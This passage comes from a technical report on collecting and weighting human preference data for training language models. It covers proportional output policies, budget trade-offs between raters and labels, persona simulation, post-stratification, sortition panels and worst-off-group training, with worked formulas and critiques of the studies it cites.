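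Slocum and colleagues offer a more adjustable version that splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to the starting model, so a developer can set them separately. Their method worked best at settings between ordinary training and full proportionality, because quality began to drop when they pushed variety further.

### Outputs in proportion to opinion

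*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* explicitly requires proportionality. It starts from the case where raters are almost evenly split between two responses. A policy trained without a penalty then always gives the response that slightly more raters prefer, so a single rater can reverse the policy completely. This happens under both RLHF and Nash learning.

The paper proposes two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to give each response a probability of at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. If that fraction is 1, the probabilities equal the shares. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group can make its favourite response certain unless it includes everybody.

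Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who like each response best, though they don't reveal the exact share. Everyone whose favourite is response A chooses A in every comparison that includes it, so their share can't exceed the lowest share A wins against any other response. The method calculates this limit for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to it.

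For example, suppose 45% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, B, A. In its worst pairwise comparison, A is preferred by 45% of people, B by 55% and C by 20%. Dividing these figures by their sum gives probabilities of 37.5%, 45.8% and 16.7%. Ordinary training without a penalty would always give B. The probabilities don't exactly match the shares of people who rank each response first, but each response gets at least 83% of its share. With only two responses, the match is exact.

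The protection against manipulation is weaker. The paper's guarantee is only that a group making up a share w of the population can't push its favourite above (w + 1)/2, so 20% of the population could in theory push its favourite to 60%.

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films:

| Method | How often people prefer its film to a random one | Level of proportionality |
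|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality had a serious drawback here, because recommending everyone's favourites means often recommending films that most people don't want. Fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion parameters gave mixed results. On invented preferences about colours, the level rose from 0 under DPO to 0.09, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On more ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating people who wanted different styles, the level rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and the win rate barely changed. With simulated differences in expertise, both measures were almost the same as under DPO.

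Making outputs proportional to opinion would spread misconceptions on factual questions. Another good objection is that much disagreement between raters may be error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. If so, favouring the majority filters out mistakes.

Proportionality also fails where the assistant needs one consistent rule. If 30% of people think it should answer a certain dangerous request, a proportional policy answers 30% of the time, and a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Even on matters of taste, a proportional policy suits fewer people than always giving the majority's choice. If 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, always giving A suits 80% of people, while a proportional policy suits 68%.

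*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* partly concedes the point. It proves that no method can both satisfy its proportionality axiom and always choose the response that a majority prefers to each alternative, when there is one. As a compromise, it adds a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits, until the policy always chooses that majority-preferred response if it exists. A developer could then use proportional outputs for advice and style, and a single answer for facts and safety rules.

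This is a reasonable division, but someone has to decide which questions belong on each side. Near-ties are still a problem for questions that need one rule, because a low β would turn the opinion of 22 people out of 40 into a firm policy. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting a 52 to 48 split takes about 6,600 independent judgments.

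## Dividing a fixed budget between raters, questions and repeated labels

A label is one recorded judgment, such as a choice between two responses. Few developers can pay for thousands of independent labels on every question. They can spend a fixed budget on more raters, more labels from each rater, more questions, or labels from several people on the same question. The best division depends on what each option costs and what the developer wants to learn.

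### How many labels to buy from each rater

Suppose recruiting a rater costs c_r, which covers advertising, screening and instruction, and each label costs c_l. Then n raters with m labels each cost n × (c_r + m × c_l). By the earlier formula, the average of their answers has variance (V/n) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], where ρ is the intraclass correlation. The best m follows in three steps:

- With a budget C, the developer can afford n = C / (c_r + m × c_l) raters.
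- Substituting this for n and multiplying out gives a variance of (V/C) × [ρc_r + (1 − ρ)c_l + ρc_l × m + (1 − ρ)c_r / m].
- Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal.

Setting them equal gives the classic cost rule:

best number of labels per rater = √((c_r / c_l) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

The rule doesn't depend on the budget C, so a developer with ten times as much money should hire ten times as many raters and give each the same amount of work as before.

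If recruiting a rater costs $20, a label costs $1 and ρ is 0.1, the rule gives √180, or about 13 labels per rater. With about $40,000 to spend, the developer could choose among these plans:

| Labels per rater | Raters | Cost | Independent answers they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | $39,900 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 1,600 | $40,000 | 5,710 |
| 13 | 1,200 | $39,600 | 7,090 |
| 30 | 800 | $40,000 | 6,150 |
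| 100 | 333 | $39,960 | 3,060 |
| 980 | 40 | $40,000 | 396 |

The team of 40 produces two and a half times as many labels as the 1,200 raters, but its labels carry less than 6% as much information about the population. Asking 1,900 people one question each is also wasteful, because most of the money goes on recruitment, but it's still far better than using the team of 40.

The developer doesn't need to know ρ precisely. Using 7 or 26 labels per rater instead of 13 would still give about 90% of the best result. If ρ is actually 0.03, the best number is 25, and if it's 0.24, the best number is 8. In both cases, 13 labels per rater would still achieve at least 89% of the best result.

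Small teams are hard to justify on cost alone. With labels at $1 and ρ at 0.1, 1,000 labels per rater would be optimal only if recruiting and training each rater cost about $111,000. Developers may have other reasons for a small team, such as skill, confidentiality or quick communication. These matter more when the raters only extend the designers' judgment and don't have to represent anybody.

### What recruitment costs in practice

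The prices in this example are illustrative, but some real ones are available from PRISM. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, which comes to about £10.50 each and £15,750 for all 1,500. This excludes platform fees and the researchers' own time. Participants gave about 46 scores each, so each score cost about 23 pence in participant pay.

Part of this cost was fixed per person, because everyone filled in a survey before the first conversation. If the survey took 20 of the 70 minutes, each new person cost £3 before giving any scores, and each score cost about 16 pence. Recruiting one more person would have cost as much as 18 extra scores, close to the 20 to 1 ratio in the example.

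PRISM's 46 scores per person are more than the rule gives for estimating a population average. But PRISM was also designed for other purposes, including showing how individuals differ, which requires many answers from each person.

The rule assumes that a developer can always recruit more people at the same price. For PRISM, samples matched to a census were available only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and each needed at least 300 people, at a total of about £3,150 in pay. Even these samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

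Elsewhere, the available workers were mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 country studies, each in a country with more than one eligible worker, and balanced them by gender where possible. In a country with only a handful of eligible workers, extra money buys more labels from the same people, which is the least useful way to spend it.

The cost rule also ignores selection bias. If the $20 raters come from a convenient online pool, raters drawn at random from the target population might cost $100 each. For $40,000, the best random sample has about 307 raters with 30 labels each. Their labels are worth about 2,360 independent answers, a third as many as the cheap raters provide. On an evenly split question, the typical sampling error rises from 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. But if opinion in the cheap pool differs from opinion in the population by more than about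 0.8 points, the expensive sample has the smaller average squared error overall. A bias of 0.8 points is small compared with the 14- and 17-point errors of the two large vaccine surveys of 2021, so a random sample can easily be worth five times as much per rater.

### How many people should answer each question

So far each label has been on a different question. A developer can also ask several people the same question, and studies disagree about whether this is a good use of money.

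Collecting several labels per question is usually not worthwhile when the goal is to estimate an average over many questions. Questions differ from one another just as raters do, so several labels on one question partly repeat each other. Let q be the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between questions. With K labels per question, the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)q, which is lowest at K = 1. Repeated labels make sense only if new questions are expensive. If each new question costs c_q and each label costs c, the cost rule used for raters also applies to questions and gives a best K of √((c_q/c)(1 − q)/q). For example, if writing a prompt costs $2, a label costs $1 and q is 0.3, the best number is about two labels per question.

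Learning how opinion splits on a particular question requires asking many people that question. If opinion is evenly split, the estimate's typical error is 16 percentage points with ten randomly chosen people, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100.

This difference in aims explains most of the apparent conflict in the research. The earliest of four recent studies, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), favoured collecting one label per item. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese, with three translators checking each translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing some of these ratings at random. They measured how often a second study would agree with the first on every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

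For the same number of ratings, one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. If the same translator judges every system's version of a document, a harsh judge lowers every system's scores alike. In the German data, assigning the work this way made rankings about twice as stable as assigning it at random.

Riley and colleagues wanted a ranking over all documents, so single ratings were the natural choice. But every simulated study drew on the same pool of only six or seven translators per language. The rankings were stable for these translators, but other translators might have ranked the systems differently. The raters were also experts who knew the task well, and the researchers caution that their advice may not apply to other kinds of rater.

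Pandita and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion with DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that each of 123 raters judged for safety. They divided a fixed number of ratings between conversations and raters in different ways, again testing whether they could detect a model with 30% of its ratings scrambled. When they simulated a rater's answers to different conversations as unrelated, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 on two measures of how well a model matches the spread of ratings. When they kept track of who gave each answer, the best number rose to 100, the highest they tried, so the true optimum could be higher. On the other measures for which the comparison was possible, the best number was the same either way, at 40 or 100 depending on the measure.

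The jump from 40 to 100 may have more to do with the total number of raters than with the number per conversation. Both cases used 1,000 ratings in total. Without tracking, the simulation drew 40 raters separately for each of 25 conversations, so nearly all 123 took part. With tracking, the same people judged every conversation, so the study could include more than 40 people only by raising the number per conversation. A developer can include many people without collecting 100 labels on each question by giving different questions to different raters.

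The best number of ratings per comment also depends on the measure of success. In the same paper's data on toxic comments, one rating per comment was best for accuracy, where the model only has to match the most common rating. For one measure of how well the model matches the spread of ratings, 20 ratings per comment was best when the simulation kept each rater's batch together.

The number of labels needed also depends on what a trained model should learn from them. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model to predict how people's answers would split, using the answers of between 3 and 100 people per pair. The results show how much of the possible improvement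 over training on majority votes each number achieved:

| People per sentence pair | Predicting the split | Predicting which pairs people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few people are often enough to estimate the share of the most common answer, which largely determines the first score. The second score also depends on the shares of less common answers, which a small group can estimate only roughly. Kohli found the same pattern in safety ratings but expects the exact numbers to vary by task.

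These results don't show how to divide a fixed budget. Kohli used the same sentence pairs throughout, so 100 people per pair cost ten times as much as 10. Kohli didn't test spending the extra money on more pairs instead.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) did test a fixed budget, though with very small panels. It used three collections of dialogues in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. The researchers first tried to predict one person's label from one or both of the other two labels. In one collection, using one other person's label made the correct prediction about 79% more probable on average, and adding the second made it a further 25% more probable. In all three collections, the second label reduced the prediction penalty by only about a third as much as the first.

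With the same total number of labels, spreading them evenly across turns did better than collecting all three labels on some turns and none on the rest in all 15 comparisons, and significantly so in 14. The task was to predict how the panel would label the next turn of the dialogue, so the result is only weak evidence about how best to measure disagreement on the turn itself. A more elaborate method, which predicted where extra labels would help most, did better than an even spread on two of the collections but was worse on the third at a budget of one label per turn.

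| Study | What the labels were for | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Ranking systems over all documents | One was better than two |
| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Detecting whether a model matches the spread of ratings | 40 to 100, depending on the measure and on whether raters are tracked |
| Kohli | Training a model to predict the split, or to spot contested items | About 10 for the split, 20 to 50 for contested items |
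| Wen and colleagues | Predicting the panel's labels on the next item | Spreading labels evenly was better than concentrating them |

In preference training, a developer who only wants to fit one pooled reward should mostly collect single labels on many different prompts. But pooling single labels hides splits between groups of raters, and those splits can make the fitted reward favour the wrong response. A mixed design can cover many prompts and also measure disagreement. In the example, each of the 1,200 raters could use 3 of their 13 labels on questions from a shared set and the other 10 on prompts of their own. That would give 12,000 prompts with one label each and 72 shared questions with 50 labels each. The developer should choose the shared questions carefully, because they are the only ones where the data would directly show how people divide.

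### Cancelling labels that are likely to disagree

Some ways of reducing repeated labels remove the disagreement that a preference dataset needs to record. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied platforms that ask several workers the same question about an image, such as whether an object is a pedestrian, and take a majority vote. They trained a model to predict when a worker would disagree with the eventual majority, and cancelled those assignments before the worker did them. In simulations on two sets of images, this removed 35% of the repeated labels and preserved over 99.9% of the majority verdicts.

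When there is a correct answer and most workers know it, this saves money. In Liao and colleagues' data, the main predictors of disagreement were ambiguous images, differences between workers and tiredness during a shift, and discarding a tired worker's mistake does little harm. But on questions of taste, the method removes people who hold the less common view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, and the platform cancels half the labels that would have gone to B. A's share rises to 75%, and a reward model fitted to the remaining labels learns a much stronger preference for A than the raters have.

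The method can also remove nearly all the work of a rater who often disagrees with the majority, even if that rater is never formally excluded. The developer would then lose much of the variety among raters that it paid for.

### Automatic ratings with a few human labels

A language model can rate responses for a tiny fraction of what a person costs, but its ratings often differ systematically from human ones. One remedy is to collect many automatic ratings and correct them with a small number of human labels.

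Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*. It assumes that a few underlying skills explain how good a response is:

quality of a model's response, as judged by a rater = sum over skills of (model's ability × prompt's demand × rater's sensitivity)

The method first estimates the models' abilities and the prompts' demands from automatic ratings alone. It then keeps these estimates fixed and uses the human labels only to estimate how much people care about each skill and how they use the rating scale. This second step needs few labels because it estimates few numbers. The researchers tested the method on pictures and text, including data from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). They report that 10% of the human labels were enough to recover the ranking of models within each category of prompt. The method could also predict the average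 human score of a model that no human had rated.

Its main weakness for preference training is that it treats all humans as one "gold-standard" rater. Disagreement between people then looks like randomness in one person's answers. If 60% of people want blunt advice and 40% want a hint, the method may predict the 60% correctly, but it cannot represent the two groups.

Its margins of error shrink as the number of human labels grows, regardless of how many people supplied the labels, so the margins will be too narrow if a few raters did most of the labelling. The second stage can only reweight skills that the automatic raters respond to, so it can't detect a preference that none of them reflects, such as a wish for religious comfort after a loss. Maia Polo and colleagues offer an optional third stage that adjusts everything to the human labels, but it invalidates the margins of error.

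Any such correction is also limited, because an automatic rater can help predict how people respond to a particular prompt but doesn't show whether the people in the sample happen to like blunt advice more than the population does. It can reduce the variation within a rater's answers (W in the earlier formula) but not the variation between raters (B).

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and automatic ratings remove half of W. For 1,000 labels from 40 raters, the effective sample size rises from 294 to 339, a gain of 15%. For 1,000 labels from 1,000 raters, it rises from 1,000 to 1,818, a gain of 82%. Automatic ratings are therefore most useful to a developer who has already recruited many people. With only 40 raters, even perfect automatic ratings can't raise the effective sample size above 400.

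### Simulated personas

A more radical saving is to replace the raters themselves. A developer describes a person to a language model and asks it to answer as that person would. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested such personas against the real people they were meant to imitate, in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*

The study used the LISS panel, a long-running survey of a random sample of Dutch households. For each of two tasks, it selected 500 participants and built a persona of each from 34 background facts, such as age and income bracket. Some personas also included a summary of the person's answers from before 2023, and some included the earlier answers most relevant to each new question. Three language models then predicted how the participants had answered other questions from 2023 onwards.

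On the survey's regular questions, the personas were much better at reproducing overall opinion than at predicting individuals:

| What the researchers compared | No information about the person | Best persona |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the real person's | 48% | 54% |
| Distance between simulated and real distributions of answers (0 is identical) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Agreement on which people belong together (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.01 | 0.13 |

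The best persona in each row comes from a different setup, and most setups scored close to zero in the last row. Even with years of a person's earlier answers, the personas matched only about six more answers in a hundred than a model that knew nothing about the person. They came closest to the real distribution of answers on family, politics and religion, and did worse on leisure, personality and social life. Accuracy was about the same for men and women and across age groups.

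The personas' performance varied far more with the answers themselves. They did best when most people gave the same answer, and worst on questions that divided people and for people with unusual patterns of answers. This is a problem for preference training, because a developer most needs extra raters for close questions and small groups.

The poor result for grouping people also matters because linking each rater's answers across questions can reveal opposing camps. Simulated answers are of little use for this if they don't preserve which opinions real people hold together.

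Generating more personas won't fix these errors, since every new persona comes from the same language model and tends to repeat its mistakes. Personas also don't remove the cost of recruitment, because the most accurate ones in the study relied on the earlier answers of real people whom LISS had recruited at random. Personas built from crowdworkers' answers would carry over the bias of the crowdwork platform.

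Jia and colleagues recommend personas mainly for designing surveys and testing questions early on, and advise checking them against human data whenever answers are likely to vary. Their study used multiple-choice questions in one country and did not include comparisons between two assistant responses. A developer who wants to use personas for such comparisons should first test them against a random sample of real raters, particularly on questions where those raters disagree.

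## Correcting an unrepresentative dataset after collection

Developers may discover only after collecting the labels that their raters don't match the target population. They can still give raters from underrepresented groups more weight during training. This takes little work and can remove much of the selection bias if the dataset has enough people from each group and those people resemble the ones who are missing.

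### Post-stratification and its price

Survey researchers have a standard method for this, post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups, such as levels of education, and look up each group's share of the population in a census or a good survey. Each respondent then gets

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

In the earlier rater pool, 70% of raters have a university degree, compared with 30% of the population. Raters without a degree therefore get a weight of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and raters with one get 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. For the user whose friend owes $200, 58% of people without a degree and 38% of people with one prefer response A, which advises asking for the money. Weighting raises A's share in this pool from 44% to 52%, which matches its share in the population.

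In preference training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by its rater's weight. The developer should also divide the penalty by the number of comparisons that rater made, or fast workers will keep their extra influence. The fitted reward is then roughly the one a representative group of raters would have produced. It can still rank the responses wrongly, because weighting doesn't change how training combines the raters' answers.

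Weighting also makes the result noisier, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. If the answers are independent and all have variance V, the weighted average has variance V × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². A random sample of k people has variance V/k. Setting the two equal gives Kish's formula for weighted data:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

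For 1,000 raters from the pool above, this comes to 568. On an evenly split question, the typical error rises from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. That increase is small compared with the 8-point bias the correction removes.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when a group is almost absent. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5 of the 1,000 raters, each of the five gets a weight of 20, and the effective sample size falls to 355. A tenth of the result then depends on the tastes of five people. Capping the weights at 5 would raise the effective sample size to 911, but the group would count for only 2.7% of the result. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that has no raters at all.

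### Copying labels from underrepresented raters

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such weights also improve a trained model. PAIR, or population-aligned instance replication, multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each label that many times in the training data.

The researchers simulated a population in which half the people are lenient about offensive language and half are strict. They started from 3,000 tweets, each with 12 labels from real people. If a share p of a tweet's labels were "offensive", a simulated strict rater would label it offensive with a probability above p, and a lenient one with a probability the same amount below p. This shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

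They then built four datasets. The last column below shows what each would contain, on average, for a tweet with p = 40% and a shift of 20 points.

| Dataset | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Labels that say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| Skewed, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Skewed, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | 30% |
| Repaired with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice | 40% |

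PAIR corrected the dataset that has nine labels per tweet. Lenient raters supply two thirds of these labels but make up half the population, so their labels get a weight of 0.75 (1/2 ÷ 2/3), and strict raters' labels get a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives whole numbers, 1 and 2, so each strict label gets one extra copy.

The copies add no new opinions. By Kish's formula, six labels with weight 1 and three with weight 2 give the same precision as (6 + 6)² / (6 + 12) = 8 independent labels. The repaired dataset has 12 rows for each tweet, and treating them as independent makes the margin of error about 18% too narrow.

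Rounding the weights to whole numbers of copies can also cancel the correction. Weights of 1.4 and 0.6 both round to 1, which leaves the data unchanged. Multiplying them by 5 first gives 7 and 3 copies, but makes the dataset five times as large. Putting the weights into the training penalty avoids the problem, and Eckman and colleagues mention this as an alternative.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset to detect offensive tweets. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability and p. The error was larger with both skewed datasets than with the representative one, and it grew with the shift. The error with the repaired dataset was almost as low as with the representative one at every shift.

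The F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no verdicts match the labels, hardly differed between the datasets. This makes sense, because skewed labels change a verdict only when opinion is almost evenly divided. In the example with nine labels, the share of "offensive" labels is about 7 points too low, so only tweets with a true share between 50% and 57% get the wrong verdict. A developer who tests a reward model only on how often it picks the preferred response could miss the same kind of error. The error would still affect policy training, which depends on the size of the reward difference.

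The results for hate speech were unclear. The repaired dataset did no better than the skewed ones, and for shifts between 10 and 20 points the representative dataset had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of the simulation and the rarity of hate speech, a label people had given to only about 17% of cases.

The simulation's design can explain much of this result. If 5% of people call a tweet hate speech and the shift is 20 points, strict raters have a 25% chance of calling it hate speech, but lenient raters' chance can't fall below zero. An equal mix of raters then gives 12.5%, while the skewed dataset with nine labels gives 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5%. Because the researchers measured calibration against the original share, a skewed dataset could appear better calibrated than one that represented the simulated population correctly.

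This problem disappears for tweets with p between 40% and 60%, where no probability reaches zero or one. On these tweets, the repaired dataset did about as well as the representative one and better than the skewed ones, for both hate speech and offensive language. Only a few hundred tweets fell in this range, but the choice of raters matters most for them.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from reweighted labels, but not that weighting would work on real raters. The simulated raters differed only in whether they were lenient or strict, and the researchers knew which were which. A developer working with real raters knows traits such as their age or education, and must assume that these predict their answers.

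### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Post-stratification becomes difficult with many attributes. Seven attributes with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, far more than the 1,394 PRISM raters whose comparisons Sana and colleagues could use. They instead match each attribute separately, using the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. A panel is eligible if each category's share of the seats is within 10% of its share among US adults, so a category with 20% of the population must get between 18% and 22% of the seats. A panel can meet all these quotas and still contain, for example, hardly any older people without a degree.

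Many panels meet the quotas, so the researchers need a rule for choosing among them. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being selected, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same attributes get the same chance. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had only 145 members, presumably because some categories had too few raters.

Sana and colleagues then train models with DPO in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they draw one panel, use only its members' comparisons, and count every member equally. For the Soft Panel, they keep all raters' comparisons but weight each rater by her chance of being selected for the panel.

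The two methods are meant to give the same result on average. Let L be a rater's average penalty, s her chance of being chosen for the panel, and k the size of the panel.

- The hard loss is the sum of L over the panel's members, divided by k.
- Each rater is on the panel with probability s, so she contributes s × L / k to the average hard loss over all draws of the lottery.
- Every panel has k members, so the chances s add up to k.
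- Dividing by k is therefore the same as dividing by the sum of the weights. The average hard loss is a weighted average of L with weights s, which is exactly the soft loss.

If a pool has three graduates and one non-graduate, and a panel needs one of each, the non-graduate is always chosen and each graduate has a one-in-three chance. The soft loss then gives the non-graduate a weight of 1/2 and each graduate a weight of 1/6. Post-stratification would give the same weights if half the population were graduates.

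To compare the models, the researchers used the public constitution that came out of the Anthropic exercise. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each of its 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers. The comparison included the untrained base model and a model trained on PRISM's US sample. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes over the data | Other models beaten, on average (out of 4) |
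|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel's model beat the one trained on all the data 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative group of raters brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

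The Soft Panel's result makes this conclusion doubtful. Both methods have the same target, and the Soft Panel uses more people. Nobody's chance of a seat exceeds 1, so by Kish's formula the Soft Panel is equivalent to at least 145²/145 = 145 equally weighted raters. If representativeness explained the improvement, the Soft Panel should have done about as well as a typical Hard Panel. But against the unweighted model, the Hard Panel scored almost 12 points above an even split, and the Soft Panel scored only 2 points above.

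The number of passes over the data could explain the difference. All the models trained for 3,538 steps, so training used each of the Hard Panel's pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. Trained models with more passes ranked higher, and the two-pass models ranked last. They all started from base models that had never been trained to hold a conversation, so repeated training on a small set of examples might have produced more fluent answers, which an AI judge would probably rank higher.

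To check whether the smaller datasets had simply changed the models more, the researchers retrained on the Hard Panel for 2,200 steps and on the US sample for 2,100, which made the overall change in the models' weights about the same as with the full dataset. The models ranked in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps. This check is useful, but the shorter runs still made about 12 passes over the Hard Panel's data and 7 over the US sample's. A better test, which Sana and colleagues don't report, would be to train for the same number of steps on data from 145 raters drawn at random from the whole pool. If that model did equally well, the quotas would not explain the improvement.

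Chance may also have played a part, because they drew only one panel. The confidence interval for the Hard Panel's 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) covers only variation between test questions. Another 145 raters who met the same quotas might have produced a noticeably better or worse model.

The panel's composition raises a further doubt. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. Yet on a test of American values, its model beat the one trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. The panel matches more attributes than the US sample, which the PRISM researchers balanced only by age, sex and ethnicity. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery's fairness helped, but they did not test this. More training passes over fewer pairs could also explain the result.

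GPT-5.2, not Americans, judged the models' answers. It ranked the answers to each question five times, and its rankings were largely consistent, but people in the United States might have ranked the answers differently.

Even the Soft Panel's small gain could come from something other than representativeness. The Soft Panel also makes a rater's total weight independent of how many comparisons she made, whereas unweighted training gives more influence to raters who made more.

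The Soft Panel's correction may also have been too weak because of how training applies the weights. Training processes the pairs in small batches and divides by the total weight in each batch. If each batch contained only one pair, that pair's weight would cancel completely. With roughly 30 pairs per batch, the weights cancel only partly, but people with very large weights still get less influence than the formula assigns them.

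A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel was more competitive when choosing a Hard Panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. This is a good reason to be cautious about discarding nine tenths of a dataset to meet quotas.

### Adjusting for how each rater uses the scale

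Demographic weights treat everyone in a group alike, but two people of the same age and education can use a rating scale very differently. In *PEBS* (2026), Raj corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

Someone who rates everything highly has a large offset, and someone who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. With only a few ratings from a person, such a line mostly captures noise. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average of all raters:

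adjusted estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings vary around a rater's line with a standard deviation of 25. A rater with five ratings has V = 625 / 5 = 125, so ω is 100 / (100 + 125), or 0.44. If her own estimate is 20 points above average, PEBS uses about 9. With 50 ratings, ω rises to 0.89 and PEBS uses about 18.

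On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores from 25.5 points, with a single line for everyone, to 23.3, a reduction of 8.6%. Separate lines without the shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. The full method needs at least five ratings per person to be worthwhile, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20.

The gain matters less for preference training than it seems. Adjusting only the offsets achieved most of it, and offsets cancel when two responses are compared. Applying a line with a positive slope to the scores also never changes which response scores higher, so the reward model predicted the same share of pairs correctly with and without the method, 68.3%. The adjusted slopes do change the size of reward differences, which affects training. The Bradley–Terry penalty fell by 5.7% on average, but a minority of raters accounted for the drop, and the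 penalty barely changed for the median pair.

PEBS also doesn't correct selection bias, because it moves its estimates for people towards the average of the raters in the dataset, who may differ from the population. It improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and made them worse for the rest. It loses the most detail about people with unusual tastes and few ratings, so if a small group supplied little data, PEBS will make its members look more like everyone else. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately when unusual views matter for a decision.

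### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach avoids population shares altogether. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group of raters and then train the policy to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group − β × (distance of the policy from the starting model)

At each step, training finds the group that is worst off under the current policy and improves the policy for that group. Group size doesn't appear in the objective, so a majority gets no more weight than a minority.

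The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then refits each model on its raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This can find groups that no demographic question would reveal. In tests with raters simulated by GPT-4, it sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, though the simulated groups had clearly different preferences.

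A single reward model served the smaller group badly in these tests:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss. On the same preferences, the policy trained with that ratio beat the original model only 45% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. This comparison may overstate MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because it seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in both groups. A policy trained the ordinary way on equal groups won 52% of the time. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

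As Shirali and colleagues point out, a rule based on the worst-off group depends on the arbitrary zero point of each group's scale. Suppose the larger group values A at 2 and the hint (B) at 0, while the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 4. Without a penalty, the best policy for the worst-off group gives A two thirds of the time, which leaves both groups with an average value of 1.33. Adding 1 to both of the smaller group's values changes none of its choices, but the best policy now gives A five sixths of the time. A developer therefore has to choose the zero points before using the rule.

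Small groups pose a practical problem too. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority, originally set at 20%, preferred short ones. As Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the minority's share towards 1%, the trained model served the minority less and less well. The minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share was about 20%.

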